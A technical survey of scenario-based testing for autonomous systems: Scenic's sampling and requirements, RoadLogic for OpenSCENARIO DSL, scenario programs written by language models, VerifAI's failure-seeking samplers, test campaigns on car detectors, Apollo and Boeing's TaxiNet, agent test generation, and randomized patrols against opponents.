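Before it draws anything, Scenic *prunes* the space, removing positions from which a requirement is certain to fail. It has four ways of doing this:

- **Containment.** On a road 7 meters wide, the center of a car 1.8 meters wide must be at least 0.9 meters from each edge. This removes about a quarter of the road.
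- **Direction.** If two cars must face each other within 30 meters, Scenic keeps only the parts of each road that lie within 30 meters of a road with traffic in the right direction.
- **Width.** If several cars must fit side by side, Scenic removes the parts of narrow roads that are too far from any other road for the group to extend onto it.
- **Reachability.** If a car must enter an intersection within 10 seconds and can't exceed 15 meters per second, it has to start within 150 meters.

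Pruning removes only positions that the checks would reject, so it doesn't change the distribution of accepted scenes. Fremont and colleagues found that pruning could cut the number of draws per accepted scene by a factor of three or more. All the reasonable programs they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds.

### What an accepted scene guarantees

Every accepted scene satisfies all the hard requirements on scenes. Accepted scenes follow the distribution the programmer wrote, conditioned on those requirements, so valid scenes keep their relative probabilities.

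Conditioning can considerably change the probabilities the programmer specified. Suppose a program puts a car in the left or right lane with equal probability, and a requirement holds at 90% of the positions in the left lane but only 10% of those in the right. The car is then in the left lane in 90% of accepted scenes. To get an even split after conditioning, the programmer has to adjust the original probabilities, and Scenic has no command that does this automatically.

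Scenic's soft requirement, `require[p]`, is a hard requirement that Scenic enforces with probability p and otherwise skips. The condition holds with probability at least p if the sampler decides once per scene whether to enforce it and keeps that decision through all retries. Fremont and colleagues claim this guarantee, but their formal definition doesn't ensure it. The definition discards every failed run, including the random decision made in it, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is the same as making a new decision on every attempt, which favors attempts that skip the requirement, so the condition can hold with probability less than p.

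For example, suppose p = 0.8 and the cars start less than 35 meters apart in a quarter of the draws that meet the hard requirements. If the sampler decides once per scene whether to enforce the distance condition, the condition holds in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of accepted scenes. If it decides again on each attempt, it accepts 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 40% of these draws, and the condition holds in only 0.25/0.4 = 62.5% of accepted scenes. Deciding on each attempt brings the share below the required 80% whenever fewer than 44% of these draws meet the condition. An implementation should therefore decide before it starts drawing.

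Scenic gives no guarantee of diversity. Fremont and colleagues describe sampling from a Scenic program as an extension of control improvisation in which the program is the randomness constraint. The programmer specifies an exact distribution instead of the bounds λ and ρ, and the scenes are only as varied as that distribution. A cap on the probability of each scene would mean little, because positions are continuous and every exact scene has probability 0. If the requirements hold on only one street of the map, every accepted scene takes place there, and Scenic does not warn the user.

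Sampling is slow when a condition is rarely met. The reported times suggest roughly a hundred draws per second. At that speed, a condition that holds once in 100,000 draws takes about 15 minutes per scene. If no scene satisfies the requirements, the sampler never stops, whereas the algorithms for control improvisation report that the problem is infeasible. The usual remedy for slow sampling is to build the condition into the placement. The example program places the parked car directly at the curb, so Scenic doesn't have to draw points all over the road until one is close enough.

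Scenic can leave some parameters to VerifAI, a companion tool that uses the results of earlier simulations to choose values more likely to cause failures. These parameters are an exception to the rule about the distribution because they need not have a fixed one, but the requirements still apply.

### Requirements that can fail during a simulation

A scene is only the starting position. Later events depend on the simulator, so Scenic can't check requirements about them in advance. Instead, at each time step, Scenic checks the requirements, runs every behavior to get its next action, and sends the actions to the simulator. The simulator then advances one step and returns the new state.

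If a requirement fails at this stage, Scenic discards the simulation and samples a new one, unless the program defines how to recover. A `require always` condition must hold at every step, and a `require eventually` condition must hold at one step or more. A behavior can also have its own conditions, such as that a car following a lane is still on the road. A *monitor*, a small program that runs alongside the simulation, can check more complex rules, such as that two particular cars enter an intersection before a third.

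Rejecting a simulation wastes much more time than rejecting a scene. If a simulation takes a minute and one in three satisfies the requirements, getting an accepted one takes three minutes on average. Reachability pruning helps by removing starting positions from which a later requirement can't be met.

These requirements also make the set of accepted tests depend on the system under test. In the example program, suppose overly cautious software makes the ego stop 15 meters before the parked car and stay there. The run then fails the last requirement, so Scenic discards it, although the tester would probably want to know about this behavior. Requiring that the cars never collide would likewise remove every collision from the results. Requirements should therefore describe the situation to be tested, while a separate check decides whether the system passed. VerifAI offers such a check, with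 rules written in a temporal logic.

Soft requirements on the starting scene can also lose their guarantee in this way. Suppose the cars must start less than 35 meters apart in at least 80% of scenes, and they do so in 85%. If half of the simulations from those scenes fail a later requirement and none of the others do, the share among completed simulations falls to 0.425/0.575, or 74%.

### Constraints without a distribution

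ASAM, a standards organization for vehicle development, publishes OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard language for the car industry. The current version, 2.2.0, came out on 19 March 2026 (ASAM, 2026). The language is meant for large-scale testing of automated driving and describes the intent of a scenario rather than its exact course. An older related standard, OpenSCENARIO XML, describes precise trajectories and the events that trigger each maneuver.

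*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an overtaking maneuver as an example. One car starts 10 to 20 meters behind another in the same lane. It moves into a lane to the left, gets 1 to 10 meters ahead, and returns to the other car's lane 5 to 10 meters ahead of it. The description doesn't specify speeds, steering or the length of the maneuver.

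In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the range "10 to 20 meters" is a constraint, and the tool may choose any value that satisfies it, even 10 meters every time. Scenic's `Range(10, 20)` is a uniform distribution, so about half of the draws are below 15. In the terms of control improvisation, the OpenSCENARIO description has a hard constraint but no randomness constraint. Users can define coverage metrics to measure how much of the range the tests have explored, but these metrics don't guarantee variety.

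| | Scenic | OpenSCENARIO DSL |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes | a random program and requirements | constraints on a sequence of maneuvers |
| "10 to 20 meters" means | every value equally likely before conditioning | any value allowed |
| The distribution comes from | the program, conditioned on the requirements | the tool |
| How cars move | behaviors written by the user | the tool finds suitable movements |

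### How RoadLogic builds a simulation

A tool for OpenSCENARIO DSL has to find movements that satisfy the description, which takes more than drawing numbers from a range. Some commercial tools do this, and Bartocci and colleagues present RoadLogic as the first open-source one. It handles a part of the language that covers driving maneuvers in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives, with conditions at the start and end of each. It works in four steps:

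1. **Automaton.** RoadLogic translates the description into an automaton whose transitions carry conditions, such as "the first car is in a lane to the left of the second".
2. **Plan.** It divides the road into cells one meter long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, for example, one second. At each step, every car may change its speed and move over by at most one lane. A solver then looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies the automaton's conditions in order.
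3. **Trajectory.** The plan gives each car a series of points to reach. A motion planner turns these into smooth driving by generating many short candidate trajectories, discarding those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and choosing the one with the lowest cost.
4. **Monitoring.** RoadLogic checks the recorded simulation against the automaton. If it doesn't comply, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

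The solver in the second step uses *answer set programming*, in which the user states a problem as logical rules and the solver searches for a set of facts consistent with all of them. The rules include the conditions from the description and general knowledge about driving. For example, cars may not collide, leave the road or change lanes twice in a row. The solver first looks for a plan with few steps, then allows one more step at a time until it finds a plan that works.

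Monitoring is necessary because the motion planner may not be able to follow the plan exactly. The plan treats a lane change as a jump from one cell to another, while a simulated car takes time to steer. As in Scenic, the guarantee comes from discarding simulations that don't comply.

Bartocci and colleagues tested RoadLogic on seven descriptions, including car following, overtaking and avoiding an obstacle. They first generated ten simulations of each, leaving all choices to the solver. All 70 matched their descriptions, and most took only minutes. But the ten simulations of a given description were very similar, because the solver typically produces the next plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. SAT solvers also tend to produce similar solutions when used alone as samplers.

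To get more variety, the researchers drew some parameters at random, such as the starting distance between the cars, and solved a new planning problem for each draw. They generated 50 simulations of each description, which were much more varied, especially where the description left a lot open. But some didn't comply, and in other cases RoadLogic ran out of time. Timeouts were most common for an overtaking maneuver in which the slower car had to stay in its lane.

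Bartocci and colleagues measured the similarity of two simulations by recording every road cell that a car occupied in each, then dividing the number of cells the simulations shared by the number occupied in at least one. If each simulation covers 100 cells and they share 50, the similarity is 50/150, or one third. They acknowledge that this measure can miss differences in speed. Two cars that drive the same route, one at a steady pace and the other braking hard, have a similarity of 1, although a tester would care about the difference.

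One of the simulations also met every condition in the description of overtaking, though no car really overtook another. The first car moved to the left lane, and the second car then moved into that lane behind it, so the first car was ahead of the second in the same lane. Adding a rule that the second car must stay in its lane fixes this. The monitor couldn't have detected the problem because it checks simulations only against the written description.

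### Programs written by language models

Writing a scenario program requires knowing the language and thinking carefully about geometry. Several research groups have therefore used language models to write Scenic programs from plain-language descriptions.

In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes a program in parts. A language model first splits the description into the road layout, the behavior of the ego, the other objects and any restrictions. It then writes the code for each part, one at a time, using the earlier parts as context and similar code from a database as examples. They tested the system on 123 descriptions from United Nations vehicle regulations, US crash data and a driving benchmark. With Gemini 3 Flash, the best model they tried, 76% of the programs ran in the simulator.

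A human evaluator then compared each of these simulations with its description. The average score was 76%, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. The scores varied widely between parts of the scene:

| Part of the scene | Score among programs that ran |
|---|---|
| Weather and time of day | 96% |
| Road layout | 91% |
| Temporary changes, such as construction zones | 83% |
| Traffic lights and signs | 75% |
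| Objects, including moving vehicles and pedestrians | 58% |

Multiplying the two percentages matters because a system can score well on accuracy when only its easiest programs run. One of the smaller models scored 100% for accuracy, but only one of its 123 programs ran.

The share of programs that ran depended heavily on the help given to the model. With the description alone, none ran. Adding an explanation of Scenic's syntax raised the share to 12%, and adding a few fixed examples raised it to 47%. Step-by-step instructions and code from the database brought it to 76%. Also adding passages from Scenic's documentation reduced it to 57%. Two earlier systems using the same model got 30% and 16% of their programs to run.

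Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, show why counting the programs that run can be misleading. They asked 11 automotive researchers to rate simulations that five language models generated from 30 descriptions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced 21 simulations, one more than GPT-4o. But its simulations often left out important elements or added others, and the researchers rated it lowest and GPT-4o highest. Even GPT-4o scored only 52.8 out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. Together, the five models earned 67% of the possible points on easy descriptions and 24% on hard ones.

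In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) generate Scenic programs from US crash reports, each with a written summary and a sketch. GPT-4o mini fills in a structured form covering the environment, the road, the vehicles, and the traffic rules that were broken. A second prompt instructs it to check every entry against the report and correct mistakes. An ordinary program then inserts the entries into a Scenic template. Because the model writes no code, it can't introduce syntax errors.

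The completed forms for 50 crashes matched forms that people had filled in on all environment and road entries, 98% of the traffic rules and 97% of the vehicles. Most of the errors came from unclear arrows in the sketches and from legal language that was hard to translate into exact rules.

These figures show how well the model filled in a form with mostly fixed options, while the 58% in the study by Gao and colleagues also counts whether the program ran and whether the simulation matched the description. The form also limits what a scenario can contain. Its only vehicle types are cars and trucks, and the templates cover only straight roads, curves, intersections and T-intersections.

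When a report lacks a detail, the template uses a fixed default. An unknown speed becomes 10 meters per second, and a vehicle whose direction is unknown comes from the opposite direction, which Safa and colleagues consider the most dangerous case. The system then varies values such as speed and starting distance within set ranges, for example from 8 to 12 meters per second. This produced 2,000 variations of each scenario, but they differ only in the values the template allows to vary. If a crash of unknown speed happened at 30 meters per second, every variation would be much too slow.

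### Errors that a compiler can and can't find

Scenic's compiler rejects programs that break the language's rules, such as those that misspell a keyword or set the same property of an object twice. It also finds circular definitions. If a car's position depends on its direction, and its direction depends on the direction of traffic at its position, Scenic can't compute either one first, so it reports an error.

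Other errors appear only after a program compiles. For example, a Scenic program's requirements may be impossible to satisfy on the chosen map, so the sampler rejects every scene it generates. Bauerfeind and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 99.9% of the programs from a specially trained model compiled, but only 58.7% produced a valid simulation.

A compiler can't check whether a program describes the right situation. Bauerfeind and colleagues note that a file containing only comments counts as correct, although it describes nothing. A program that puts a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road also compiles, runs and satisfies all its own requirements. Compilers are least likely to find small errors in complex spatial relations and behaviors. *ScenicRules* (2026) found that such errors remained in programs written by language models, although the programs mostly followed Scenic's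 syntax.

| Error | How it can be found |
|---|---|
| misspelled keyword, property set twice, circular definition | compiler |
| requirements that no scene satisfies | sampler keeps rejecting |
| required event never happens | every simulation is discarded |
| missing pedestrian, car on the wrong side | comparing a simulation with the description |
| range too narrow, wrong probabilities | comparing many scenes, or reading the program |

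Even a person can easily miss the last kind of error. If the trigger distance in the example program should vary from 5 to 40 meters but the program says `Range(10, 20)`, the correct program could also have produced every simulation it generates. A reviewer who watches a single simulation can't detect the mistake, because the error is in the distribution. Testing may then miss a failure that occurs only at the missing distances.

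## What generated scenarios have found in autonomous systems

Between 2019 and 2021, several test campaigns used Scenic programs to look for faults in a car detector, a self-driving car and a taxiing aircraft. That software is now out of date, so the failure rates don't describe current systems. But the campaigns recorded in detail how the failures arose and whether they recurred outside the simulator, and testers in 2026 still use the same tools.

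### A car detector under chosen conditions

In their 2019 study of Scenic, Fremont and colleagues tested squeezeDet, a neural network that draws a box around each car in a road image. Scenic generated the scenes, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V rendered them as images. The researchers trained the network on 4,000 images of one to four cars in varied weather and light, then tested it on three new sets of images. *Precision* is the share of the network's boxes that match a car, and *recall* is the share of cars that it finds.

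| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| mixed conditions | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| sunny, at noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| rainy, at midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights, the network still detected the cars, but more of its boxes were wrong. Testing only on the mixed set would not have revealed this weakness. Fremont and colleagues suspect that the training images included too few rainy nights, because the default weather settings made rain less likely than sunshine.

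They also investigated a single failure, in which the network detected three cars in an image of one car seen from behind. One image isn't enough to determine which features caused the mistake, so they wrote variants of the scene that each varied a few features and kept the rest fixed, and generated 150 images from each variant.

| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| nothing (the original image) | 33.3% |
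| background | 50.5% |
| position, but always close to the camera | 53.1% |
| any position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| model and color of the car | 80.3% |

If varying a feature removes most of the errors, that feature probably contributed to the failure. Here, the car's model and color mattered most and the background least. Further variants showed that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also contributed, and that the model made little difference when the car was close.

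To repair the fault, the researchers replaced 400 of the training images with ones that fit the broadest description of the failure, cars close to the camera. Precision on a mixed test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell by about one point. Using only close cars seen at a shallow angle raised precision to just 84.0%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image lowered it to 78.7%, presumably because the network overfitted to that one picture.

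Another experiment started with 5,000 images from a public dataset, captured while the game's own software drove around at random, and replaced 5% of them with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another. Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, and performance on the original kind of image stayed the same. The results varied by several points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The test images came from the same game as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector improved on real roads.

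### From simulation to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether failures found in simulation also occurred with a real car. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving program, and turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, pausing partway. The Scenic program randomized how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused. A test counted as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other (the car's front bumper is 2.1 meters from its center).

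The researchers ran 1,294 tests in a digital copy of a Californian test site, and 2% were unsafe. They then repeated seven of these tests at the site itself, with a dummy on a motorized platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| safe, and unlike any unsafe case | 2 | 5 | 0 |

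One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended in a collision. The 62.5% recurrence rate is very imprecise because the eight runs repeat only two cases. Both cases came from the same cluster of simulated failures because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce the others. Even if all eight runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would extend from about 24% to 91%.

Each of the two unsafe cases also had at least one safe run on the track. The study doesn't establish what caused each safe run, but it lists several differences between the track and the simulation. An operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and satellite positioning errors could shift the car's starting point. The simulator only approximated the car's motion and sensor data, and Apollo ran on different hardware. Both cases were also close to the threshold in simulation, with minimum distances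 of 2.23 and 1.91 meters, so a small difference could make them safe. In four track runs of the first case, the minimum distance ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 meters.

To find out how much of the gap came from inaccurate setup, the researchers took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They measured the difference between two paths as the largest deviation in either meters or seconds. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 units, so setup errors can't explain the whole gap. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The repeated simulations also differed from one another, by 1 to 4 units on average. Since the simulator is deterministic, Apollo or its connection to the simulator must have introduced this variation.

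Recordings from the track suggested causes for the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

Such checks are expensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

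### Finding the same situation in real recordings

A check that takes fewer resources is to search existing recordings for the situation in which a simulated system failed, then run the system on the matching data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents such a search for single images. An image matches a Scenic program if the program has a nonzero probability of generating the same arrangement of objects. Each image has labels that list the type, position and direction of its objects. The algorithm translates the program into arithmetic constraints, and a solver checks whether the labels satisfy them.

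Three people and an algorithm searched 700 street images from Boston for five situations, such as a pedestrian in an intersection. The algorithm found all 49 matches that all three people agreed on, plus 20 others. Twelve of these were real matches that the people had overlooked. The other eight were false matches caused by wrong labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the intersection instead of on the sidewalk. Neither the people nor the algorithm found a match for one of the situations, so developers know what kind of data they still need to collect.

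*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to video, where the movements must also match. In a test on 20 clips, five for each of four situations, the search classified 16 correctly, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5, both now old language models. The four errors came from wrong labels for the cars' movements. The search is fast when a program contains few objects, but it may have to try every way of pairing them with the objects in a clip. With eight objects there are 40,320 pairings, and the search exceeded its ten-second limit.

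Both studies evaluated only the search. Neither ran a driving system on the matching data to see whether a simulated failure recurred, so the track experiment is the only one of these studies that measured recurrence. Recordings can show whether a detector misses a pedestrian, but unlike a track test, they can't show what would have happened next if the car had braked, because the recorded scene can't change.

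### Combining random generation with a search for failures

Most random tests of a reasonably good system pass, as 98% did in the pedestrian study, so Scenic's companion tool VerifAI can guide the search towards failures. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop in which a *sampler* picks values for the parameters, a simulator runs the test, and a monitor calculates how close the system came to breaking its rule. For example, an aircraft that must stay within 1.5 meters of a line and strays by at most 1.2 has a margin of 0.3 meters. VerifAI records the result in a table and can pass it back to the sampler.

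A Scenic program can combine this search with random draws, for example by taking the colors of cars from real-world statistics while the search chooses the distance between them. VerifAI offers several samplers:

- **Uniform random sampling** ignores earlier results.
- **A Halton sequence** also ignores them but covers the range more evenly. For a single parameter between 0 and 1, it can begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, so that new points keep filling the gaps. The sequence is entirely deterministic, which is fine for testing but would be useless against an opponent.
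- **Cross-entropy sampling** divides each parameter's range into buckets and gradually shifts probability towards the buckets that produce failures.
- **Bandit sampling** also favors buckets with many failures but gives extra credit to those it has rarely tried. The name comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

The bandit method picks the bucket with the highest score. The score is the fraction of the bucket's tests that produced failures plus √(2 ln t / k), where t is the total number of tests and k is the number in that bucket. Suppose that after 100 tests, one bucket has produced 20 failures in 50 tests and another has produced 1 failure in 4 tests. The first scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83 and the second scores 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77, so the method picks the second bucket for the next test.

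In an early demonstration, Dreossi and colleagues searched for failures of a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. They found that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then changed lanes too late and crashed. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) later applied VerifAI to software that predicts how other road users will move.

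### An aircraft that lost the centerline

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes random and guided tests of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. Its neural network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera image, and a controller steers towards the centerline. The Scenic program varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the time of day, clouds and rain. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second simulation.

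In more than 4,000 random tests, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of tests. Plotting the results against each parameter revealed several causes. TaxiNet did poorly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed its own and interrupted the markings.

It also did badly on clear afternoons, although the runway was easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. They repeated the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon problems disappeared. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, it passed all the tests it had failed, so every failure came from the network.

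They then trained new versions of the network on images from Scenic, always using the same number of images.

| Training images | Tests that met the requirement | Tests in which the aircraft left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| original | 55% | 9.1% |
| random draws from the general program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sequence over the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| random draws with more starts near the crossing and the beginning of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

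The last version did better at the crossing but still usually strayed several meters there, and it did worse than the other two new versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues point out that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system.

### More failures or more variety

The TaxiNet study also shows how much a guided search can narrow the tests. At first, a test had a 10% chance of starting in each 200-meter stretch of the 2,000-meter runway. After about 1,200 guided tests of a retrained network, cross-entropy sampling had given 79% to the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 meters, 16% to the one before it, 5% to the first 200 meters, and about 1% to the other seven stretches combined. The entropy of the starting stretch fell from 3.3 bits to about 1 bit. This helps find more examples of a known failure, but such a search would rarely revisit the other seven stretches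 and could miss a different fault there.

Adding only concentrated failures to the training data also worked poorly. Fremont and colleagues took the network that met the requirement in 82% of tests and enlarged its training set by 20%. Varied images from the general program raised the rate to 85%. Images from the distribution learned by the guided search left it at 82%, and images of the crossing only lowered it to 73%.

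*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared three samplers by running each for 30 minutes on seven driving scenarios based on common types of crash. A test counted as a failure if the centers of two cars came within five meters of each other.

| Sampler | Failures found | Spread of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Halton | fewest | even |
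| bandit | slightly fewer than cross-entropy | in between |
| cross-entropy | most | concentrated |

Bandit sampling therefore seems to be a good compromise, but the only evidence on variety is a plot of the sampled points. The study didn't count the distinct kinds of failure each method found, and it used the Halton sequence as a stand-in for random sampling. The five-meter rule is also crude, since two cars in neighboring lanes can pass safely with their centers less than five meters apart.

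A search also needs a score that reflects partial success. In another test, the car under test approached an intersection with five other cars and had to keep its distance from each. When a test counted as a failure only if the car got too close to all five, cross-entropy sampling found no failures, probably because nearly all tests scored the same. With five simulations running in parallel, a bandit method that gave credit for each additional violation, in order of priority, found tests in which the car got too close to all five.

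These methods can miss failures that depend on a combination of parameters, because the bandit sampler scores each parameter separately. In the first version of TaxiNet, dark clouds made performance worse at 8 a.m. and better at 2 p.m. If half of the tests fail at each time and in each type of weather, no time or type of weather looks worse than the others. Random sampling doesn't have this bias, though it may need many tests to find a rare combination.

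Guided search also changes what a failure rate means. With random sampling, the share of failed tests estimates the probability of failure under the distribution in the Scenic program. That share also depends on the search when the search favors failures, so Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure only from their Halton samples.

### Driving systems and robots in 2026

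The benchmark *ScenicRules* combines Scenic programs, bandit search and a ranking of 19 driving rules, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to braking smoothly. Its published tests use 200 common situations and 27 near-accidents based on California crash reports. The 200 common situations are a small but varied subset of the more than one million ways a generator can combine the movements and relative positions of several road users.

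A list of features describes each situation. With two other vehicles and a pedestrian, there are seven features and 3,232 possible combinations. The selection method repeatedly adds the combination that differs most from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen. Because a combination already in the set has distance 0 from itself, the method can't alternate forever between two extremes, as maximizing the total distance can.

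After 100 choices, every remaining combination differed from a chosen one in at most two features. This is a checked guarantee of coverage, but it doesn't bound probabilities. The chosen situations can still miss a failure. If a car fails only when it turns left while an oncoming car goes straight and a pedestrian crosses, the nearest chosen situation may lack two of these three conditions.

The experiments covered a hand-written planner and a learned driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator, with 30 guided tests per situation. When the rules are in strict order, an error score gives each rule twice the weight of the next. Four rules would have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the first counts for more than breaking all the others. The table gives the average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

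| Situations | Driving software | Tests that broke any rule | Average error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| common, vehicles only | planner | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| common, vehicles only | learned policy | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| common, with a pedestrian | planner | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| common, with a pedestrian | learned policy | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| near-accidents, vehicles only | planner | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| near-accidents, vehicles only | learned policy | 96.5% | 0.252 |
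| near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | planner | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | learned policy | 92.7% | 0.105 |

These percentages count every kind of rule violation, including leaving the center of the lane or accelerating too sharply, so they aren't crash rates. The low scores in the common situations suggest that most violations there were of less important rules. The tests also exposed different failures in the same situation. In one simulation, a car going straight through an intersection hit an oncoming car that was turning left. In another, the car going straight swerved to avoid the collision and left the road.

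Whether a scenario counts as a failure depends on how the researchers wrote and ranked the rules. Their ranking matched people's preferences between pairs of driving paths 81% of the time, close to the 84% rate at which a typical person agrees with the group. But when people compared ways of driving past nearby pedestrians, most preferred the car to hold its course, while swerving to leave more room ranked higher under the rules.

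The published results don't compare the guided search with random sampling, so they don't show how many of the failures are due to the guidance. Both driving programs are also simple, and the researchers plan to test more advanced ones. The *Scenarios* page of the ScenicRules benchmark's documentation now lists 300 common situations, including 100 with three other vehicles.

Safa and colleagues used their Scenic reconstructions of crash reports to test a more complete driving system, the open-source Autoware. Random variations of the crashes reproduced the expected traffic violations and also exposed failures that human reviewers hadn't anticipated, some caused by vehicle control problems. This is a good reason to vary a known crash instead of replaying it once. *VAST* (2026) also connects Scenic to Autoware and adds a dynamic map to the simulation.

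For other autonomous systems, *AutonomyLens* (2026) describes each test as a structured record of the task, the surroundings, the moving objects, and sources of difficulty such as wind gusts or poor satellite reception. One task is to track a person in a dense area. A language model can suggest variations that might improve coverage, but each must pass validation and review. Review can remove unsuitable tests but can't ensure that every important kind appears.

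### Tests for language-model agents

A *language-model agent* carries out tasks, such as sending an email or booking an appointment, by calling software tools. A test consists of a request, the available tools and the data they return, so a generator can work from a structured description of these, much as Scenic works from a map and a library of cars.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses such descriptions to generate harmless tasks for a study of how safely agents use tools. A generator receives a list of the tools and their parameters, the format of the data, and five or six example tasks. For example, a tool for sending email requires a recipient and a text, while the sender, title and attachment are optional. This information makes valid tests more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because a language model may not follow the format it is given.

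*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds checks after generation. Ordinary programs check the structure of each test, and a language model checks its meaning. If a part fails, the system generates it again with feedback until it passes. The researchers then run three commercial agents on the test, and at least two people independently review the results. The researchers keep only tests that both reviewers approve.

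This is a form of rejection sampling that guarantees only that every accepted test passes the structural checks. Neither the language model nor the reviewers can guarantee that a request is unambiguous or that the expected answer is correct. The reviewers also see how the three agents responded, which could influence the kinds of test they accept.

Neither procedure guarantees diversity, because neither bounds how often a particular kind of test appears. The examples and checks are only meant to encourage useful and varied tests. The methods for automata and grammars could provide such a bound for the structure of a tool call. For example, the email tool's three optional fields can be present or absent in eight combinations, and an improviser could give each combination a probability of exactly 1/8 while making every call valid. People would still have to check whether the request makes sense,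 because the improviser couldn't.

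## Randomness as a defense against exploitation

Under the cap ρ, an opponent who has to guess the whole trace in advance succeeds with probability at most ρ, even if the opponent knows the improviser's program and the probability of every trace. With g different guesses, the chance is at most gρ.

In the patrol demonstration that Fremont describes, the drone has to visit each of five locations exactly once on 80% of its routes. The locations can be visited in 120 orders, and there are 13 ways to divide five visits into groups of one to three between recharges, which makes 120 × 13 = 1,560 efficient routes. Their probabilities must add up to 0.8, so the lowest possible cap on the probability of any one route is 0.8/1,560 = 1/1,950, which agrees with Fremont's figure of about 1/2000. An opponent who guesses one route a day for a year has about a 17% chance of being right at least once.

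The improviser for this problem took 0.38 seconds to build on a laptop and 26 microseconds to generate a route. It chose only the order of the stops, and a separate motion planner computed the flight paths between them. A real drone then flew the patrol without hitting any obstacles. The demonstration had no opponent, so the evidence for the patrol's security is the calculation above.

### What the cap leaves open

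An opponent often needs to know much less than the whole route. If someone wants to meet the drone when it first returns to its base, "after the first stop" is the right guess for 54% of the efficient routes, because seven of the 13 groupings begin with a single visit. The patrol that almost always crossed the larger of two rooms had the same weakness. In an extreme case from Fremont, an improviser that produces strings of 100 bits with ρ = 2⁻⁵⁰ may start every string with fifty 0s, because the other fifty bits provide all the required randomness. Labels solve this problem if the designer knows which feature the opponent cares about.

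The opponent may also watch part of the trace before acting. If the drone's first four visits are to four different locations, the fifth is to the remaining one with a probability of at least 80%. The cap still gives some protection. If what the opponent sees can take k different values, the chance of then guessing the full trace is at most kρ, because the best guess for each value has a probability of at most ρ. Seeing which of the five locations comes first therefore raises the bound from 1/1,950 to 1/390. But k grows quickly as the opponent watches longer, and the bound soon exceeds 1.

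A third weakness is in the source of the randomness. Computers usually generate long sequences of random-looking numbers from one short number, the *seed*. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can reproduce every trace exactly. Even a secret seed limits the variety, since a seed of s bits can lead to at most 2ˢ traces, and at least one of them has a probability of 2⁻ˢ or more. If the two-drone simulation took its seed from the second of the day at which it starts, it could produce only 86,400 different routes, even though its calculated cap was about one in 450 billion. The guarantee therefore requires a long, unpredictable and secret seed.

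### Targets of unequal value

The cap applies equally to all traces, but an attacker usually prefers some targets to others. A *security game* models these preferences. The defender has too few guards to cover every target and commits to a probability for each possible schedule. The attacker learns these probabilities, for instance by watching for several weeks, but doesn't know today's schedule. The attacker chooses the target with the highest expected gain. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

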